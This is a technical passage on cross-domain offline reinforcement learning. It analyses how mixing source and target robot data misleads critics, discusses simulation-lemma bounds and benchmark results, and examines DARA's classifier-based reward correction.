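The critic has fitted its data perfectly, but the data describe an environment that does not exist. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the best values for the environment whose transition probabilities equal the dataset's frequencies. Here, a jump succeeds 90% of the time in that environment, although it always succeeds in the source and always fails in the target. The 90% only reflects the dataset's mix of source and target jumps. With 99 source jumps instead of 9, the critic's estimate would be 8.91. Plain mixing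 also discards the label identifying where each transition came from, so the critic cannot distinguish two predictable environments from one unpredictable one.

Their formula for extrapolation error (true value minus estimate) shows how the damage spreads. In this problem's notation it is

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\big(P_{\text{tar}}(s'|s,a)-\hat P(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[\hat Q(s',a')]\Big) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\text{tar}}(s'|s,a)\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[\epsilon(s',a')]$$

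where $\hat Q$ is the value computed from the dataset. The first sum weights each error in probability by the value at stake. For the jump it is $(0-0.9)\times 9 + (1-0.1)\times 0 = -8.1$. The second sum carries errors back from later states. It is zero here because the critic has the right values for both landing places, but it matters one step earlier. Suppose a target transition correctly records the robot walking up to the ditch for no reward. That step is worth $0.9\times 1 = 0.9$ if the robot then plays safe, and the critic gives it $0.9 \times 8.1 = 7.29$. The record is accurate and its value is still wrong.

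A support constraint does not exclude jumps, because they make up half of the logged actions and so pass any reasonable threshold. BCQ's generative model would propose a jump about half the time, so at least one of ten candidates would be a jump 99.9% of the time. BCQ's second critic does not help either, because both critics learn the same value, 8.1, from the same records.

### What CQL and IQL do with the jump

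CQL has a better chance because it lowers values as well as restricting choices. In the exact tabular version that Kumar and colleagues analyse, the ratio $\pi(a|s)/\pi_\beta(a|s)$ for a policy that always jumps is $1/0.5 = 2$ for jumping and 0 for the safe step. The deductions are therefore $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, and the values become

$$Q(\text{jump}) = 8.1-\alpha, \qquad Q(\text{safe}) = 1+\alpha$$

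The safe step wins only if $\alpha$ exceeds 3.55. (This assumes that each landing place offers a single action, so that CQL deducts nothing there.)

A larger $\alpha$ still doesn't make the policy safe. As the actor shifts away from jumping, the deduction for jumping shrinks and the one for the safe step grows, until the two values meet. The policy then jumps with probability $0.5 + 1.775/\alpha$:

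| $\alpha$ | Share of jumps | Average return in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 85.5% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 67.8% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 51.8% | 0.48 |

The policy jumps at least half the time however large $\alpha$ becomes, because CQL pulls it towards the behaviour policy, which jumped half the time. Always taking the safe step would earn 1. The first two columns of the table would be the same if the jump really were worth 8.1 in the target, because CQL's deduction depends on how often the dataset contains the action and would be just as large in that case.

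CQL's theory is misleading when someone adds source data, because the $\alpha$ it requires for a lower bound falls as examples accumulate. With a thousand source jumps, sampling error would be tiny and a very small $\alpha$ would appear to be enough, but the estimate for the jump would be close to 9. In the original example, the estimated value of the always-jump policy is a true lower bound only if $\alpha$ is at least 8.1.

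IQL avoids only unlogged actions, and the jump is logged. Its critic averages over the recorded next states and again values the jump at 8.1. Kostrikov and colleagues use that average to guard against "lucky" outcomes, but most of the jump's recorded outcomes in this dataset are false, so the one accurate record looks like bad luck. With the expectile $\tau$ at 0.9, the value of the state at the edge of the ditch is 7.39, when it should be at most 1. At $\beta = 1$, the actor's weights then raise the share of jumps from 50% to 99.9%.

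*DARA* shows the same failure on a simulated two-dimensional map. Liu and colleagues collected source data on the map, then added an obstacle to create the target environment. They trained MPO, which imitates logged actions weighted by their estimated value, on the source and target data together. The resulting policy did not adapt to the obstacle, and its critic assigned higher values to the blocked moves than a critic trained with DARA's correction did.

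Removing the nine source jumps solves the problem in the ditch example. The critic then learns from only the one target jump, whose outcome is 0, and both plain Q-learning and IQL select the safe step. If the data held no target jump, removing the source jumps would leave jumping as an unlogged action, which support constraints and pessimism were designed to handle and handle well. However, it is hard to know which source transitions to remove, especially when the target data contain no jump to compare them with.

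Wrong transitions can also make a good action look bad. If the jump instead fails in the source and succeeds in the target, the mixed critic values it at $0.9\times 0.1\times 10 = 0.9$, just below the safe step, although its true value is 9. More pessimism cannot correct this error, because the estimate is already too low.

### How large can the error be?

The jump example has one bad action and a known cost. A more general approach is to ask how much any policy's return can change between two environments, given how far apart their dynamics are. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which for one state and action is

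$$D_{\text{TV}}\big(P_{\text{src}},P_{\text{tar}}\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'}\big|P_{\text{src}}(s'|s,a)-P_{\text{tar}}(s'|s,a)\big|$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two environments. It is 0 when the probabilities agree and 1 when the environments have no possible next state in common. If a step always works in the source but slips 1% of the time in the target, the distance is 0.01, while for the jump it is 1.

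With rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, the standard bound is

$$\big|J_{\text{tar}}(\pi)-J_{\text{src}}(\pi)\big| \le \frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a} D_{\text{TV}}\big(P_{\text{src}}(\cdot|s,a),P_{\text{tar}}(\cdot|s,a)\big)$$

Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, give a proof. It begins with an exact identity:

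$$J_{\text{tar}}(\pi)-J_{\text{src}}(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{tar}}}[V_{\text{src}}(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{src}}}[V_{\text{src}}(s')]\Big]$$

The outer average is over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the target, and $V_{\text{src}}$ is the policy's value in the source. No value can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in magnitude, so a distance of $D$ can change the expected value of the next state by at most $2Dr_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Replacing the average distance with the largest one gives the bound. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the number of steps at which the dynamics can differ, and the other for the rewards that each difference can affect. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this type of result the simulation lemma and traces it to Kearns and Singh (2002).

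Take $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, and a largest distance of 0.01. The bound is

$$\frac{2\times 0.99\times 1}{0.01^2}\times 0.01 = 198$$

Returns in this environment lie between −100 and 100, so two returns can never differ by more than 200, and a bound of 198 rules out almost nothing. The bound would fall to 10 only if the largest distance were about 0.0005, meaning that outcomes differed about once in 2,000 attempts even at the worst state and action. A target dataset of 5,000 transitions spread over a continuous range of states is too small to confirm that.

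Part of the looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual argument lets the environments drift apart by another 1% of probability at every step without limit. After 200 steps the total would be 200%, which is impossible. They track the probability that the two environments still share, which is at least $0.99^t$ after $t$ steps, or about 13% after 200. For rewards between 0 and 1 that are the same in both environments, their bound is

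$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-D)}$$

where $D$ is the largest total variation distance. Rewards between −1 and 1 double it, which gives 99.5 in place of 198.

The same information can't give a tighter bound, because there is a pair of environments that reaches this one. Suppose the source robot receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The target robot does the same but has a 1% chance per step of falling, after which it receives −1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, their returns are 100 and about 0.5. The bound has to be large because a small difference in dynamics can lower the return this much when its effects are permanent.

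Total variation distance is a poor measure for the simulated robots. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic unless someone adds noise, so any change in the next state, even by a millimetre, makes the distance 1. A robot with slightly heavier legs therefore gets the same distance as one with no working legs. At that distance, the standard bound is 19,800. Lobel and Parr's bound is 198, which still excludes almost nothing.

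The identity in the proof is more informative because it compares the values of the next states. If a mismatch never changes the expected value of the next state by more than 0.1, the returns differ by at most $99\times 0.1 = 9.9$. Along similar lines, Qiao and colleagues derive a smaller constant for the standard bound by assuming that nearby states have similar values. But they still use total variation as the measure, which requires a further limit on how far apart two states can be.

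Taking the worst case over all states and actions also doesn't show which policies are at risk. In the ditch example, the largest distance is 1 because of the jump, yet a policy that always plays safe earns the same in both environments. Averaging the distance over the states and actions the policy visits would show this. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version that uses the average error over the training data, plus a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data. That average is still hard to measure with little target data.

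The standard bound shows that the difference in returns falls to zero if the largest distance does, and that a given mismatch can matter more over a long horizon. Because the bound is only an upper limit on that difference, it can't predict how much a particular mismatch will reduce the return or show that source data will do harm. It also compares the same policy in two environments, so a policy that is useless in both can satisfy it perfectly. Bounds on the gap to the best target policy also need a term for the policy's quality. Lobel and Parr show that a policy chosen as the best for the wrong environment can lose up to twice the bound, which here comes to 199 out of a possible 200.

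Bounds can help with design choices even when they are too loose to serve as guarantees. *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples* (2024) studies how much weight to give the source dataset relative to the target dataset. Its bound falls as the dynamics gap shrinks, and it implies that the best weighting may not be all source, all target or an equal split. If the datasets are simply mixed, their sizes determine the weighting. With 40,000 source samples and 1,000 target samples, as in the paper's video-game experiments, the source gets about 98% of the weight. In the ditch example, the critic would assign the safe step a higher value than the jump only if each source jump had less than 1/72 of the weight of the target jump. Applying that weight to the whole source dataset would also suppress every source transition that is still correct in the target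 environment.

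## Does adding source data help or hurt ordinary offline methods?

In the ditch example, nine false records outweighed one true one. But a realistic source dataset also contains much that is true of the target, which a learner with little target data may badly need. In the main experiments on this question, simply mixing source and target data lowered the scores of two algorithms and raised the scores of three.

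The results are in one table of *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Wen, Bai and colleagues. The table covers nine tasks, with medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for each of halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d. Target-only training uses 10% of each D4RL dataset. Plain mixing adds a full source dataset from a robot with altered body mass or a noisy joint. The source dataset has one million transitions, or two million for medium-expert, so source data makes up 91% of the mixture for medium and medium-expert data and 98–99% for medium-replay. Each score is an average over five random seeds.

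The table prints scores for individual tasks. Adding up the nine normalised scores in each column gives these totals:

| Algorithm | All target data | 10% of target data | 10% plus mass-shifted source | 10% plus joint-noise source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 734.1 | 530.6 | 351.2 | 380.8 |
| SPOT | 773.0 | 414.6 | 351.5 | 369.5 |
| BCQ | 467.7 | 252.6 | 352.4 | 398.8 |
| CQL | 575.2 | 242.0 | 292.6 | 368.9 |
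| MOPO | 379.5 | 31.4 | 55.1 | 57.5 |

Adding source data lowered IQL's total score by about a third and SPOT's by 11–15%. It raised BCQ's total by 40–58% and CQL's by 21–52%. MOPO also improved, but it still averaged only about 6 points per task, so its policies were useless with or without source data.

IQL's total drops by 179 points, which is much too large a drop for random seeds to explain. If the nine tasks vary independently, the spread that Wen and colleagues report for the mass-shifted runs implies a standard deviation of about 14 points in the total.

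Of these algorithms, IQL trained on the small target dataset alone performed best. Its total score of 530.6 is more than 130 points above the best result from mixing source and target data. A specialised method built on IQL can therefore score far higher than plain mixing but barely higher than target-only training, as DARA does with 546.6 on the mass-shifted tasks.

### The published percentages

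The same table also gives an average percentage change for each algorithm, but these averages are easy to misread. Measured against its own full-data scores, BCQ improves from −48.3% with a tenth of the target data to −17.7% when source data is added. The table gives the second figure as −50.1%, which makes adding source data look slightly harmful, because it uses a different baseline there: the best full-data score of any algorithm on each task.

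*Beyond OOD State Actions* first reported the averages for BCQ, CQL, SPOT and MOPO, with the same two reference points. IQL is an exception. Its figures of −25.8% and −48.4% can be compared with each other because recalculation shows that both use IQL's own full-data scores.

In *DARA*, Liu and colleagues mixed source data with 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the target data on walker2d, and called most of the improvement "a pittance" next to what the algorithms had lost by giving up the full target dataset. An engineer with an afternoon of logs doesn't have the full dataset, so the relevant measure is the share of that loss that the source data recovers. In the table above, BCQ recovers 46% with mass-shifted data and 68% with joint-noise data, while CQL recovers 15% and 38%.

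### How much independent evidence is there?

The evidence comes from three papers, but each algorithm's result rests on essentially one set of runs. The BCQ, CQL and MOPO scores in *Beyond OOD State Actions* match those in *DARA* on every task the two papers share, and Wen and colleagues report the same numbers again. *Beyond OOD State Actions* added results for SPOT, and Wen and colleagues added results for IQL.

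*DARA* also gives some measure of how noisy those runs are. Target-only scores should be the same whichever mismatch the source has, but they differ between the paper's mass and joint-noise tables, presumably because the runs used different seeds or different tenths of the data. BCQ scored 58.0 on hopper's medium-expert data in one table and 44.6 in the other. On walker2d's medium-expert data, it scored 32.5 and 44.5.

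The two later papers use the baseline scores from the mass tables for both mismatches. On walker2d's medium-expert data, this makes adding joint-noise data appear to be a gain (32.5 to 40.6) instead of a small loss (44.5 to 40.6). Using the joint-noise baselines would change BCQ's total gain from 146 to 126 and CQL's from 127 to 133, so both methods still gain overall, but a 10-point difference on a single task means little.

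The dataset versions probably differ too. Wen and colleagues name version 2 of hopper's medium data, but they took the full-data scores from each algorithm's original paper, and the CQL and MOPO papers used the first version of D4RL. Wen and colleagues also list medium-replay target sets that are a tenth the size of the first version's, although version 2's are larger. This uncertainty makes comparisons between algorithms less reliable than comparisons of one algorithm with and without source data.

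Later papers mostly repeat the general claim. Qiao and colleagues, in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, write that simply merging the datasets causes suboptimal performance, citing Wen and colleagues. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) says that merging "may" do so, and *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* says that using source data directly often suffers from distribution shifts that "can" make it harmful. "May" and "can" fit the table better, since mixing helped BCQ and CQL on most tasks.

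### Useful coverage and false outcomes

An experiment in *Beyond OOD State Actions* comes close to separating the harm done by wrong next states from the benefit of wider coverage. Liu and colleagues made artificial source data by copying states, actions and rewards from the target dataset and changing only the next states. The copies added no coverage, only false outcomes. In one version, the new next states came from a rough learned model. In the other, they were the recorded ones plus random noise centred on zero. SPOT then trained on the target data and the copies together:

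| Target dataset (10%) | Target only | With noisy copies | With model-generated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 62.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 13.7 | 12.8 | 0.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 69.0 | 66.3 | 0.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 65.4 | 67.4 | −2.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 18.6 | 14.8 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 84.0 | 82.6 | 0.5 |

The model-generated copies ruined every policy. This is an extreme case, because the model generated transitions while it was still learning, and its early predictions were probably far off. Random noise did little damage outside hopper's medium data. That makes sense if the critic averages over recorded outcomes, because errors in opposite directions then largely cancel as long as the value changes smoothly from state to state. This may also be why all five algorithms did better with joint-noise source data than with mass-shifted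 data, since joint noise pushes the outcome in both directions, while a lighter body changes it in a consistent way.

False next states cannot be the only source of harm. *DARA* includes pure behaviour cloning, which has no critic for a wrong next state to mislead. Adding mass-shifted data still lowered its score on hopper's medium data from 27.9 to 17.6, and adding joint-noise data lowered it on halfcheetah's medium-replay data from 36.5 to 24.6. This is probably because the source policies learned to control a different body. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that even two "medium" behaviour policies differ when they were trained under different dynamics. An action that suits a light hopper can be a poor choice for a heavy one, so copying it can hurt even a method that ignores next states. Over the 15 medium, medium-replay and medium-expert comparisons in *DARA*, however, adding source data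 raised the cloning total from 254 to 295, so the benefit of more examples usually outweighs this harm.

There is also direct evidence that the mixture contains useful coverage that ordinary IQL cannot use. On walker2d's medium-replay data with altered mass, IQL scored 12.3 on target data alone and 18.0 with plain mixing. After DARA adjusted the source rewards in the same mixture, IQL scored 83.9, slightly above its full-data score of 82.2.

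### Is a strong baseline the reason mixing hurts?

IQL and SPOT did best on target data alone, and they were the only two methods that did worse when source data was added. The same pattern appears across individual tasks. Excluding MOPO, there are 72 comparisons between target-only training and mixing. Mixing lowered the score in 15 of the 18 comparisons where the target-only score was above 60, with an average change of −24 points. It raised the score in 35 of the other 54, with an average change of +8 points.

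A simple explanation is that an algorithm that scores well with target data alone has further to fall when source data are added. The target-only totals for these four algorithms range from 242 to 531, but their totals with joint-noise data all lie between 369 and 399. With mass-shifted data, the totals for IQL, SPOT and BCQ are within about one point of each other. If source data make up more than 90% of the mixture, they may largely determine how good the final policy is, and whether mixing helps then depends on how well the algorithm did with target data alone. The near-tie in totals is partly luck, however, because the algorithms can score very differently on a single dataset. On walker2d's medium-expert data with altered mass, SPOT scored 14.3, BCQ 55.2 and IQL 84.3.

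This explanation has two weaknesses. First, all 18 of the high target-only scores belong to IQL or SPOT, so the effect of a strong baseline can't be separated from something particular to those algorithms. Mixing also lowered IQL's score in six of the eight comparisons where its target-only score was below 60. On halfcheetah's medium-replay data with altered mass, BCQ scored 40.1 and SPOT 37.6 with the mixture, but IQL fell from 37.6 to 15.7. Second, if a target-only score is high by luck, the score after any change will tend to be lower, and the repeated baselines in *DARA* show that luck can shift a score by 10 points or more.

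BRAC-p, an algorithm that penalises the policy for moving away from the behaviour policy, also scored poorly on target data alone, and it does fit the pattern. Its total over the same 15 comparisons in *DARA* was 274 with target data alone and 601 with source data mixed in. On walker2d's medium data with altered mass, its score rose from 6.4 to 70.0.

### Dataset grade

If coverage were what mattered most, source data should help most with medium-replay. Its target sets are by far the smallest, while the source still supplies a million transitions. The average change from mixing, over three robots and both mismatches, is:

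| Algorithm | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | −13.2 | −7.0 | −34.7 |
| SPOT | −9.6 | +9.9 | −18.4 |
| BCQ | +5.1 | +20.4 | +15.6 |
| CQL | +14.4 | −3.0 | +18.2 |

BCQ and SPOT behave as the coverage explanation predicts, but CQL doesn't. It scored below 10 on every medium-replay task with target data alone and below 4 with a million source transitions added, although it had scored between 27 and 49 with the full target datasets. On medium-replay, IQL's scores fell less than the other methods' did, but its target-only scores on hopper and walker2d were only about 13 and 12, so they couldn't fall far.

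Medium-expert data did IQL the most harm. It already scored between 81 and 112 on a tenth of these large datasets. On walker2d its target-only score of 111.7 matched its full-data score of 111.2, so there was nothing for the source to add. Mixing reduced it to 84.3 with altered mass and 66.5 with joint noise. (The random grade, which only *DARA* covers, can't settle much, because BCQ and CQL score no more than about 11 on hopper and 7 on walker2d even with the full random datasets.)

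Some individual results differ sharply from the totals. SPOT lost overall, but mass-shifted data raised its score on hopper's medium data from 62.5 to 86.0, matching its full-data score. Its entire loss with mass-shifted data came from walker2d and halfcheetah's medium-expert set. IQL gained slightly on two walker2d datasets with altered mass. BCQ gained overall but fell from 37.1 to 25.7 on hopper's medium data. CQL had the largest gain, from 49.5 to 109.9 on walker2d's medium-expert data with joint noise, close to its full-data score of 111.0. Plain mixing can occasionally make up for nearly all of the missing target data, but neither the dataset's grade nor the algorithm is a reliable guide to when it will.

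### Larger mismatches and training in sequence

Larger changes to the robot did not lead to larger losses in performance. Wen and colleagues also trained IQL with source data from robots that had nearly immobile joints or altered bodies, such as a halfcheetah with almost no thighs. The target datasets were the same sizes as before, so the target-only total of 530.6 is still the baseline. Adding source data lowered the total to 458.8 for the restricted joints and 431.7 for the altered bodies, compared with 351.2 for a change in mass.

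Mixing in source data lowered the score on all nine tasks with restricted joints and on seven of the nine with altered bodies. The results were noisy, though. Hopper's medium-expert score with restricted joints was 60.3, with a spread of ±37.8 across seeds.

Another difference in the source data may explain the smaller loss. For these robots, every source dataset was a million transitions stored during a training run, whatever the grade of the target data. For medium-expert tasks, that halves the amount of source data and replaces expert runs with a mixture of good and bad ones. Another possible explanation is that a badly restricted robot may spend its time in postures that the target robot rarely visits, where false outcomes do less harm. These results cannot separate the two explanations.

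An ordinary algorithm can also train on the source data first and then continue on the target data, which keeps false transitions out of the final stage. *DARA* compares the approaches on the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert sets for hopper and walker2d, with either altered mass or joint noise. BCQ's total score over these 12 comparisons was 373 with target data alone, 515 with plain mixing and 478 with training in sequence. CQL's totals were 412, 563 and 577, in the same order. For both algorithms, training in sequence did better than mixing under joint noise and worse under altered mass. With altered mass, BCQ trained in sequence scored 22.7 on walker2d's medium-expert data, compared with 32.5 with target data alone.

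## Can lowering rewards steer the policy away from transitions the target does not allow?

Simply mixing the source and target data fails at the ditch because the jumps in the source data appear to lead to high reward. One remedy keeps those jumps in the dataset but lowers the reward of every source transition, with larger reductions for transitions that are less likely in the target. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains on the altered rewards. Liu and colleagues introduced this approach for fixed datasets as DARA (dynamics-aware reward augmentation), which they adapted from DARC, an online method.

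### From matching runs to changing rewards

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, designed DARC for a robot that can practise freely in the source and only occasionally in the target. They wanted it to practise only in ways that would also work in the target. To express this, they define an ideal distribution over whole runs $\tau$, in which a run is likely if the target dynamics permit it and its reward is high:

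$$p(\tau) \propto \rho_0(s_0)\prod_t P_{\text{tar}}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

A policy that practises in the source produces runs with a different distribution:

$$q(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_t P_{\text{src}}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t|s_t)$$

DARC looks for the policy that minimises the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$. The starting-state terms cancel, which leaves the equivalent problem

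$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_t \Big(r(s_t,a_t) - \ln\pi(a_t|s_t) - \ln\frac{P_{\text{src}}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{P_{\text{tar}}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}\Big)\right]$$

The $-\ln\pi$ term encourages varied actions and is common in online algorithms. The log ratio corrects for the difference in dynamics. It is zero when a transition is equally likely in both environments, positive (a penalty) when it is more likely in the source, and negative (a bonus) when it is more likely in the target.

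If the best target policy's returns in the source and target differ by no more than a permitted amount, DARC's policy is guaranteed to earn a target return within twice that amount of the best. The assumption is plausible for the warehouse robot, since a gait that suits stiff hips should also work with healthy ones. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) argues that the assumption may fail when the dynamics differ greatly, and finds that DARC's policy then performs much worse in the target. Part of the problem is that DARC makes the policy's runs in the source resemble good target runs, but the same policy can produce different runs in the target.

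DARA arrives at the same log ratio through a lower bound on the probability that a run in the target is optimal. It changes the reward of every source transition to

$$\tilde r(s,a,s') = r(s,a) - \eta\,\Delta(s,a,s'), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{P_{\text{src}}(s'|s,a)}{P_{\text{tar}}(s'|s,a)}$$

and leaves the target rewards alone. (The DARC paper defines the correction with the opposite sign and adds it.) The weight $\eta$ is an adjustable setting. The learner still needs protection from unfamiliar actions, so DARA runs on top of methods such as BCQ and CQL.

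### Estimating the ratio with two classifiers

The learner knows neither set of dynamics, and predicting a full distribution over next states is hard for a robot with many joints. DARC and DARA avoid this by training two classifiers to guess which dataset a record came from. The transition classifier, $q_{sas}$, takes the state, action and next state as input. The action classifier, $q_{sa}$, takes only the state and action. Bayes' rule connects them to the dynamics:

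$$P_{\text{src}}(s'|s,a) = \frac{p(\text{source}|s,a,s')\;p(s,a,s')}{p(\text{source}|s,a)\;p(s,a)}$$

The same equation holds for the target. Dividing one by the other removes $p(s,a,s')$ and $p(s,a)$, and the logarithm of what remains is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q_{sas}(\text{source}|s,a,s')}{q_{sas}(\text{target}|s,a,s')} - \ln\frac{q_{sa}(\text{source}|s,a)}{q_{sa}(\text{target}|s,a)}$$

Suppose the transition classifier gives a recorded stride a 0.9 probability of coming from the source, and the action classifier gives it 0.5. The odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so $\Delta = \ln 9 - \ln 1 = 2.20$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the stride's reward falls by 0.22.

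Now suppose that the leg lands in the same place in both environments, but the source's behaviour policy took this stride nine times as often. The transition classifier again gives 0.9, because most such strides come from the source. The action classifier also gives 0.9, so $\Delta$ is zero, as it should be. Without the action classifier, the stride's reward would drop by 0.22 because the stride is common in the source data. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the action classifier from DARC, performance on a damaged robot arm fell considerably.

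Liu and colleagues also learned a model of each environment and took the ratio of the two models' predictions. On hopper with altered mass, the classifiers scored higher than this method in 16 of 24 comparisons, though Liu and colleagues describe the two approaches as similar.

### Charging for the jump

If the jump always succeeds in the source and never in the target, the exact log ratio is infinite. DARA limits $\Delta$ to between −10 and 10 and sets $\eta = 0.1$ for all simulated tasks, so a transition can lose at most 1. Applying that maximum charge to the nine source jumps in the ditch example gives

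$$Q(\text{jump}) = 0.9\times(-1) + 0.9\times(0.9\times 10) = 7.2$$

The safe step is worth 1, so the policy still jumps. It would choose the safe step only if $\eta$ exceeded about 0.79. The numbers in this example are invented, but the limitation is real. DARA lowers the reward for a false transition, but the Bellman backup still uses the value of the false next state.

Repeated penalties are more effective. A gait that relies on the old hip range at every step is penalized at every step, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ an endless series of penalties of 1 lowers the return by 100. DARA should therefore work better against a gait that constantly depends on transitions the target does not allow than against a single such transition that greatly raises the return.

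The correction can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. If the jump fails in the source but succeeds in the target, plain mixing already undervalues it. Penalizing the nine failed jumps lowers the estimate further, from 0.9 to 0. Only the one target record shows that the jump can succeed, and changing the source rewards cannot add more evidence.

When Liu and colleagues placed the obstacle only in the target version of their two-dimensional map, the corrected rewards produced a policy that went around it. They then moved the obstacle to the source, where they collected 100,000 random transitions. With no target data, the policy never found the short path through the space the obstacle had occupied in the target. It gradually found the path as they added between 1,000 and 10,000 target transitions.

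Their ant experiment resembles the warehouse robot's situation. One leg joint could swing about 30° either way in the source and only half as far in the target. Along a source run, the learned correction lowered rewards where the leg moved beyond the target's range and raised them where it stayed within. The reductions were in the right places, but the increases are harder to justify, because with deterministic dynamics an exact ratio would not change the reward for a transition that is the same in both environments.

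### DARA's results on the simulated robots

On medium-expert hopper data with altered mass, CQL scored 59.7 with target data alone, 53.6 with plain mixing and 99.7 with DARA. The last score slightly exceeds the 98.7 that CQL reached with the full target dataset. The results for the other datasets with altered mass vary widely:

| Dataset | BCQ: target only | BCQ: mixed | BCQ: DARA | CQL: target only | CQL: mixed | CQL: DARA |
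|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 37.1 | 25.7 | 38.4 | 43.0 | 44.9 | 59.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 9.3 | 28.7 | 32.8 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 58.0 | 75.4 | 84.2 | 59.7 | 53.6 | 99.7 |
| Walker2d medium | 32.8 | 50.9 | 52.3 | 42.9 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 6.9 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 32.5 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 49.5 | 63.5 | 93.3 |

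About four-fifths of CQL's gain over plain mixing came from the two medium-expert datasets. On medium-replay, CQL with DARA scored lower than it did with target data only. BCQ improved by 2 points or less on every walker2d dataset, where most of its gain had already come from mixing. MOPO never scored above 17.2 on these tasks, even with the correction.

A separate set of runs gives a much less favorable picture. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Return Augmented Decision Transformer for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, used DARA as a baseline. They took the same mass-shifted and joint-noise source datasets but drew a different tenth of the target data. Adding up the hopper and walker2d scores for the three grades and both mismatches gives these totals over 12 comparisons:

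| Algorithm and experimenters | Target only | Mixed | Mixed, with DARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, Liu and colleagues | 373 | 515 | 600 |
| CQL, Liu and colleagues | 412 | 563 | 710 |
| BCQ, Wang and colleagues | 838 | 907 | 911 |
| CQL, Wang and colleagues | 905 | 850 | 873 |

DARA's average gain over plain mixing falls from about 7 points to 0.3 for BCQ, and from 12 points to 2 for CQL. The original paper's most striking result, for CQL on hopper's medium-expert data with altered mass, becomes 82.1 with target data alone, 70.5 with mixing and 72.1 with DARA.

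The choice of target data may explain some of this. Liu and colleagues kept the last tenth of each dataset, while Wang and colleagues sampled evenly across runs. A medium-replay dataset records a policy as it improves, so the last tenth should contain better behaviour than an even sample. But CQL scored 9.6 on hopper's last tenth and 71.4 on the even sample, so differences in implementation probably matter too. The weak baselines in the original runs may also have left DARA more room for improvement.

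### The real robot

Liu and colleagues also trained a policy for the A1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. They could not measure the real robot's position, so the real transitions had no rewards. They used these transitions only to train DARA's classifiers, which do not need rewards, and trained the policy on simulator data with corrected rewards. Without rewards for the real data, they had no target-only policy to compare with.

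On ground with obstacles, the correction increased the distance walked in 300 steps in all five reported comparisons. BCQ's distance rose from 0.85 to 1.35 metres, 1.15 to 1.41 metres and 1.27 to 1.55 metres on three datasets. CQL's rose from 0.92 to 1.40 metres and 0.77 to 1.32 metres on two. On flat ground, BCQ improved from 2.16 to 2.47 metres with medium-expert data, but CQL hardly changed. With medium-replay data, BCQ did not learn to walk on flat ground, with or without the correction.

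### Why the estimate is fragile

Eysenbach and colleagues say DARC's main limitation is that the source dynamics must be sufficiently random. The usual simulated robots are deterministic, so the exact log ratio is zero for a perfect match and infinite for anything else, which is the same weakness total variation distance has. After a change in body mass, a perfect transition classifier would therefore give almost every source transition the maximum penalty, including those whose errors are too small to matter. DARA can separate small mismatches from large ones only because its classifiers are imperfect.

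Limiting $\Delta$ keeps the penalties finite but doesn't restore that distinction. A maximum penalty of 1 is also large for these tasks. In hopper and walker2d, the agent earns 1 per step just for staying upright, so the penalty can cancel the incentive not to fall. Some later filtering methods replace the log ratio with a bounded measure.

The classifiers may also memorise individual records when there are few target transitions. Eysenbach and colleagues added random noise to the classifiers' inputs to prevent this, and DARC performed poorly with too little or too much noise. Small errors in the probabilities have large effects when a classifier is nearly certain. If its output changes from 0.99 to 0.999, its log odds rise by 2.31, which is more than the whole correction in the stride example.

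DARA's scores also fell sharply when Liu and colleagues reduced the target data. On walker2d's medium-expert data with altered mass, CQL with DARA scored 93.3 with 10% of the target dataset, 0.1 with 5% and −0.3 with 1%. BCQ with DARA declined less abruptly, from 57.2 to 29.7 and then 20.6. Even 1% of this dataset is 20,000 transitions, four times the newer budget of 5,000. The reduction could have lowered scores by making the classifiers worse or by leaving less target data to train the policy, and these runs don't distinguish between the two.

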